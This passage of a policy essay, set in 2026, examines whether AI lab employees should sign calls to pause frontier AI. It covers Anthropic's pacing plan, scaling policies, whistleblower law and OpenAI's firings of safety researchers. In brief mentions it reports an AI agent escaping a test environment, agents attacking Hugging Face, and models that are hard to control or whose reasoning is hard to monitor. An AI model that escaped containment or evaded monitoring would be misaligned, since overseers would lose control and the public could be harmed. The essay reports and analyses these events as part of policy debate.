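Six weeks after the petition, Amodei adopted its title and aim. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

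Amodei's plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

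Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once. Amodei was explicit that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

Amodei went further on 30 November. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic had delayed training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei also wants a law requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. Waits of 60 to 90 days would allow at most four to six such steps a year, compared with 26 for a 14-day wait, although training time would reduce both numbers.

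On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that their post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

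Critics found similar gaps in Amodei's September plan. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that bank supervisors work only because they are backed by serious government penalties. Karpf also observed that Amodei, though very concerned, was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. In a longer version, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked whether the industry should police itself at all, and pointed out that Amodei was winning the race he proposed to slow. Amodei's later call for legislation partly answers this criticism, since a law could supply the missing penalties.

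Both companies have now shown that one lab can slow down alone for a while. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a test environment, "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent on the morning it announced its delay, though one morning's trading is weak evidence, especially when there were rumours that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. A six-week delay is also far shorter than most campaigners want. Still, the claim that competition makes any unilateral restraint impossible looks too strong.

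### Influence from inside

Some employees accept that the race is dangerous and think they can make it less dangerous by staying at their labs. People have long argued about whether safety researchers should work at frontier labs at all. That argument is relevant to signing because researchers who take these jobs to gain influence have a reason to avoid anything that might reduce it.

Lab researchers can study the most capable models before release, see how the company trains them, and help shape its decisions, all of which are hard to do elsewhere. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, announced that he was leaving a grantmaker, where he had led research on AI risk, to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. Few positions outside a lab have as direct an effect on how an AI system behaves. And if worried people refuse such jobs, the companies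 will hire others, who may worry less.

Amodei makes the same case for the whole company, arguing that the industry is safer because Anthropic exists. He calls the mechanism a "race to the top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, but that a safety-minded company in the lead also speeds up everyone else.

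Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, describes how this can go wrong. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, later led a research infrastructure team, and left about three months before writing the letter. Zarkesh still considers Anthropic's leaders sincere, but sees that sincerity as the source of the problem. Employees who believe their company is the most likely to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do research on making AI more capable. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later saw pushing ahead as desirable.

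Critics add that safety researchers make a company look respectable. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". An Anthropic spokesperson responded that the company remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre.

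The argument from replacement depends on the job. A safety researcher who leaves may be hard to replace, but an employee whose work makes training faster is contributing to the danger, even if someone else would have done that work. The argument from access will weaken if outside evaluators get the access that Amodei proposes.

Pressure on a person's judgement is harder to measure. Carlsmith wrote that he was speaking only for himself, but he had shown the post to communications staff at both organisations before publishing it. The staff may not have changed anything, but people write differently when they know their employer will read the draft. Outsiders face pressures too. Zarkesh's doubts hardened during months of conversations with people at other labs, AI safety researchers and journalists. The change may reflect clearer judgement from a distance, or the influence of these new contacts.

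Even if an employee is right to stay at a lab, that justifies refusing to sign only if they also believe that signing would reduce their influence there and that this influence is worth more than their signature. At Anthropic, it would be hard to believe that signing *Pacing the Frontier* would reduce an employee's influence, since the chief executive signed it. It is more plausible that signing a call to prohibit what the company is building would.

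### Responsible scaling policies

In its responsible scaling policy, first published in September 2023, Anthropic tied further AI development to safeguards and promised to pause under certain conditions. For more than two years, its staff could point to that promise when people urged them to call for a pause.

Such a policy consists of if-then commitments. The company names a dangerous capability in advance, such as substantially helping someone make a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model has the capability and the specified safeguards aren't ready, the company must stop until they are.

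Evan Hubinger of Anthropic argued in 2023 that an if-then commitment is a better kind of pause than one with a fixed date. It begins when a danger appears and ends when the company has dealt with it, whereas a six-month halt begins even if current models aren't dangerous and ends even if no one has made them safer. An if-then commitment is also easier to agree to, because a manager who doubts that AI is dangerous expects the condition never to apply. Governments could later turn the companies' conditions into law. Until then, each company would write its own tests, judge its own results and be free to change the rules.

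Anthropic changed its safety policy in February 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, that this third version abandoned the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. By Mowshowitz's account, Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The company has also argued that a pause by one lab merely changes which lab is in front.

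Anthropic now also publishes dated safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists one from 19 February 2026, to build an internal system at least as good at getting around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons as all the outsiders it pays to try. The goal was due by 1 January 2027, and the company met it in October 2026. That is a real achievement, but a goal of this sort doesn't include a rule for what happens to training if the company misses it.

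The weakened policy is one of the charges in *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety organised and published on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reported that the organisers specifically cited the dropped commitments to pause. More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, according to the Center's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*).

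The signers include Nate Soares and Holly Elmore, but also Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible, so a signature is weak evidence of whether someone favours a ban. None of the roughly 90 people named on the statement's page lists a current job at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Anthropic's employees also face an awkward choice, because the statement condemns their company for a race that its rivals are in too.

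Amodei had answered similar criticism from Calvin in October by listing steps Anthropic had taken for safety to its own disadvantage. It had supported California's SB 53, put strong safeguards against biological weapons on its models, delayed a model called Mythos, and refused to sell to companies based in China. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled some matters better, including a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law and a company comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Mowshowitz thinks a company can be the best available option and still fall short of what the situation needs.

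These costly choices are evidence that Anthropic sometimes puts safety ahead of revenue, though they don't replace a rule for when it must. Amodei now writes that if Anthropic came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop", and the six-week delay makes that more credible. But employees now have to persuade the company's leaders to stop, whereas under the old policy they could compare a test result with a written threshold and say that the company had to.

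Anthropic employees can therefore no longer cite a binding company commitment to pause as a reason not to call for one. The idea of an if-then commitment is still viable, but the events of February suggest that someone other than the company has to enforce it. People who prefer conditions to dates may also object less to the FLI superintelligence statement than to the 2023 pause letter, because the statement sets conditions and no date.

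## Whether speaking out costs employees their jobs or influence

Campaigners propose conditional pledges because signing alone looks risky, and some employees decline to sign because they expect to lose influence. Both groups assume that employees who speak out suffer for it. Some lab employees have, but the best-documented cases involve people who left a company or dealt with outsiders, which is different from signing a petition.

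### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between their equity and their freedom to criticise the company. OpenAI paid its staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of future profits. Employees who left were given a release to sign, which barred them from ever criticising OpenAI and from revealing that this non-disparagement agreement existed. Anyone who did not sign within sixty days could lose all their units, including those they had already earned. OpenAI also ran the annual events at which people could sell units and could exclude former employees, so even someone who kept their units might never be able to sell them.

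Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he resigned that April. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) estimates that he was risking nearly $2 million in vested equity. He said this was about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel theirs. It also released them from the non-disparagement terms, except where those terms were mutual. Kokotajlo kept his equity, but he couldn't have known he would when he turned the agreement down.

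Outsiders could not tell whether people who had left OpenAI before then kept quiet because they had no complaints or because they had signed. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had also included such terms, and promised that Anthropic would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

### The Right to Warn letter

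Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former lab employees published the Right to Warn letter on 4 June 2024. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they protect people who report lawbreaking, and many of the risks the signatories feared were not yet illegal.

Eleven of the thirteen signers had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, all from OpenAI, including all four who still worked there. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only person to sign by name while employed at a frontier lab. Two years later, nearly a quarter of the launch-day signers of *Pacing the Frontier* were anonymous, about half the proportion among the thirteen. This is consistent with people hiding their names less when their employer agrees with them, though thirteen people is a very small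 sample for comparison.

The signers asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. Make no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and do not punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
2. Set up an anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. Let current and former employees raise concerns publicly, provided that they protect trade secrets.
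4. Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

In reply, OpenAI agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and pointed to its anonymous hotline and new safety committee. Google declined to comment. OpenAI had by then largely conceded the first principle. The fourth is much harder for a company to accept because it would let an employee decide that the other channels had failed.

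### What the law protects

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected whistleblowers whose job at an AI company includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. The company may not retaliate against them for reporting a danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide a way to report anonymously within the company.

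The protection is narrow. It probably doesn't cover an engineer who makes training faster, and it doesn't cover posts on social media. Sayidali and colleagues also criticise the threshold for danger, which is more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

They prefer the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would protect employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. If an OpenAI employee had foreseen that a model might escape its test environment and reach Hugging Face, and had warned a government body, it is unclear whether current law would have protected them. The bill is meant to cover such cases. It would also stop companies from using arbitration clauses to keep these disputes out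 of court.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Congress was still working on it in early December, so the protections were not yet law. In September, Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

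From August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends the bloc's general whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act. Those rules mainly protect reports made within a company or to an authority, and protect public disclosure only in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public. They offer little protection to an employee who thinks superintelligence should be illegal, because the Act does not prohibit building it. Most staff of the three main labs also work outside the EU, in the United States or Britain.

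#### Signing a petition as political activity

All these laws protect people who report something, such as a danger or a breach. Someone who signs the FLI superintelligence statement is asking governments to change the law, not reporting anything about their employer. That is political speech, but the First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies, so it would not stop a lab from firing them.

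Two California laws would probably protect employees who sign a public call to pause or ban superintelligence. Section 1101 of the state's Labor Code forbids employers to have any rule or policy that prevents employees from taking part in politics or controls their political activities. Section 1102 forbids employers to use the threat of dismissal to make employees follow, or refrain from following, a particular line of political action. In *Gay Law Students Association v. Pacific Telephone* (1979), the California Supreme Court held that political activity includes promoting a cause, not just taking part in parties and elections.

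Asking governments to prohibit superintelligence, or to build the means to slow AI down, fits that description well. A letter asking one company to change its products fits less well, and a promise to stop work probably does not fit at all, because refusing to do one's job is more than speech.

Motive is hard to prove. In *Couch v. Morgan Stanley*, federal courts sided with a firm that had dismissed a financial adviser after he won election as a county supervisor. The firm objected to the demands of the office, not to his politics. A lab that wanted to dismiss a signer could likewise give another reason, which the signer would have to show was a pretext. The two sections also give little help to someone whose manager merely stops asking for their opinion, and Google DeepMind's staff in London cannot rely on them.

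### Signers and critics at OpenAI

Leo Gao's case bears most directly on whether signing puts an employee's job at risk. In October 2025, a newsletter reposted in Stephen's Lighthouse's *Open letter demands halt to superintelligence development* (2025) named Gao as a current OpenAI employee who had signed the FLI superintelligence statement, which publicly asked governments to prohibit what OpenAI was trying to build. Nine months later Gao signed *Pacing the Frontier*, again as an OpenAI employee, so signing the first statement had not ended Gao's career there.

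One person's experience is little evidence of the odds. Even if all fifteen lab employees whom FLI counted had kept their jobs, the risk could still have been substantial. If each had run an 18 percent risk of dismissal, independently of the others, the chance that none lost a job would have been 0.82^15, or about 5 percent. Fifteen people keeping their jobs would therefore rule out a very high risk, but not a risk high enough to worry someone with a mortgage or a work visa.

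#### The October 2026 firings

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had all posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) collected some of the posts. Balesni had written that AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill all humans. Wang had written that the danger of speeding towards recursive self-improvement was hard to overstate. Korbak had written on 11 September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy to be allowed to say so.

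OpenAI said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information. On the day of the firings, it also alleged a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). After the researchers published a letter disputing this, OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI did not say publicly what the sensitive information was.

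The Wall Street Journal reported more detail on 22 October. According to *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), the Free Press Journal's summary of that report, the investigation began after a September article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly improved performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI suspected a leak. Its security staff called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

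Some of the safety researchers fired by OpenAI had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher outside the company. OpenAI considered Signal an unapproved channel but said that its use was not the only reason for the firings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026).

The researchers deny breaking any rules. Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that the company itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring and, according to the letter, had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.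 Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) quotes the three as warning that the company's communications about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak".

Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have a genuine rule about confidential information and enforce it more strictly against its critics. To find out whether OpenAI did this, one would need to know what the three shared and how the company treated less outspoken employees who used the same app. The timing doesn't settle the question, because the article about Astra and the researchers' posts both appeared in September.

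OpenAI had made similar dismissals in April 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, Silicon UK reported. Aschenbrenner, who worked on the team for controlling future superintelligent systems, said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi recounted that Aschenbrenner had removed the confidential material first, and that OpenAI objected to a line about planning for human-level AI in 2027–2028. Aschenbrenner called his dismissal retaliation.

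In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. As Sayidali et al. point out, almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation, and coworkers who see this may decide to keep quiet.

These cases suggest that dealing with outsiders is riskier than signing. Neither OpenAI nor the three researchers fired in October attributed the dismissals to a petition. Signing a petition doesn't require sharing confidential information, so it doesn't give the company a reason to fire anyone. It may still draw attention to the signer, who would be wise to follow the rules on phones, documents and messaging apps especially carefully.

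### Employees' bargaining power

Some employees have criticised OpenAI and apparently got what they wanted. In 2025 Greg Brockman, its president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums) that backs candidates who favour the AI industry. Employees criticised the donation as an attempt by OpenAI's leadership to block regulation. The group expected another $25 million from the couple early in 2026 but did not receive it.

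Brockman had decided to back out of the donation months before the press reported it on 30 September. The report came the day before OpenAI fired the three researchers, which made the two events look like part of one struggle. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) gives most of the sequence. The group told the New York Times in February that the money would arrive by the end of March. In May Brockman said in an interview that he disagreed with some of the group's spending.

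*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that on 1 June Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, showed staff a draft of a blog post about the company's politics. In the published post, OpenAI said that no outside political group spoke for it. Ten days later, Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote to staff that he felt terrible about the distraction and had "no plans to donate more at this time".

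Lovely credits the employees in the headline, and Brockman's message partly supports this, since he mentioned the effect on people at the company. But he had other possible motives. He had doubts about how the group spent its money, and its politics were reflecting badly on OpenAI. The group could also manage without him, since it had received $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The payment was already late before Kwon showed anyone the draft, so Brockman may have been hesitating for some time.

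Brockman opposed Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York who supported states' right to regulate AI, but the biggest donors among OpenAI's staff gave hundreds of thousands of dollars of their own money to Bores and groups backing him. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, described this as a split within the company. In July, according to Stan, some of them announced a joint contribution of over $200,000 to a competing super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance. That was less than 1 percent of the gift that Brockman withheld. He had already told staff of his decision, so the contribution cannot have caused it. The Guardrails Alliance still credited his reversal to pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, though as a rival group it had an interest in saying so.

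Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, explained that executives might listen to employees because few people can do the research that frontier labs depend on. Competition for these researchers has pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep them. Employees said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to supporting some of it, including a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" the company.

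OpenAI said its policies follow from what it sees in its technology. Executives also had reasons to change course that were unrelated to their staff, because the public was turning against AI and some regulation had come to seem inevitable. The employees who claim credit for the change may be right, but they are judging their own influence.

Even if they are right, their experience is a poor guide for most of their colleagues. A researcher whom every competitor wants to hire can annoy the company's president and find another job within days, but a recruiter or junior engineer often can't. The people available to speak out are also those who stayed. By Kokotajlo's count in Fortune (2024), nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on long-term risks left in the several months before August 2024. Some of them may have left because they had too little influence, and a reporter looking for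 influential critics inside OpenAI in 2026 would have missed them.

News coverage is also selective because reporters cover firings and public reversals, but not a manager who quietly stops consulting an employee. This matters most for the argument about influence, because employees who fear losing influence mainly fear being sidelined rather than fired. Measuring that loss of influence would require comparing signers' promotions, projects and access to decisions with those of similar colleagues who didn't sign.

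By November, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were clashing with executives over unreleased models that were hard to control in tests, more than two dozen sources told Axios. Some staff wanted training to stop completely, while others thought the models could be reined in, according to a summary by Farrell (2026), *Staff at Anthropic and Open AI sound alarm on advanced models*. Many of the sources were anonymous and called executives out of touch with safety, so they were evidently willing to argue with their bosses but not to be quoted by name.

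Anthropic announced its training delay six days after the report. The timing alone does not show whether employees had persuaded Amodei, who had been calling for slower progress since September.
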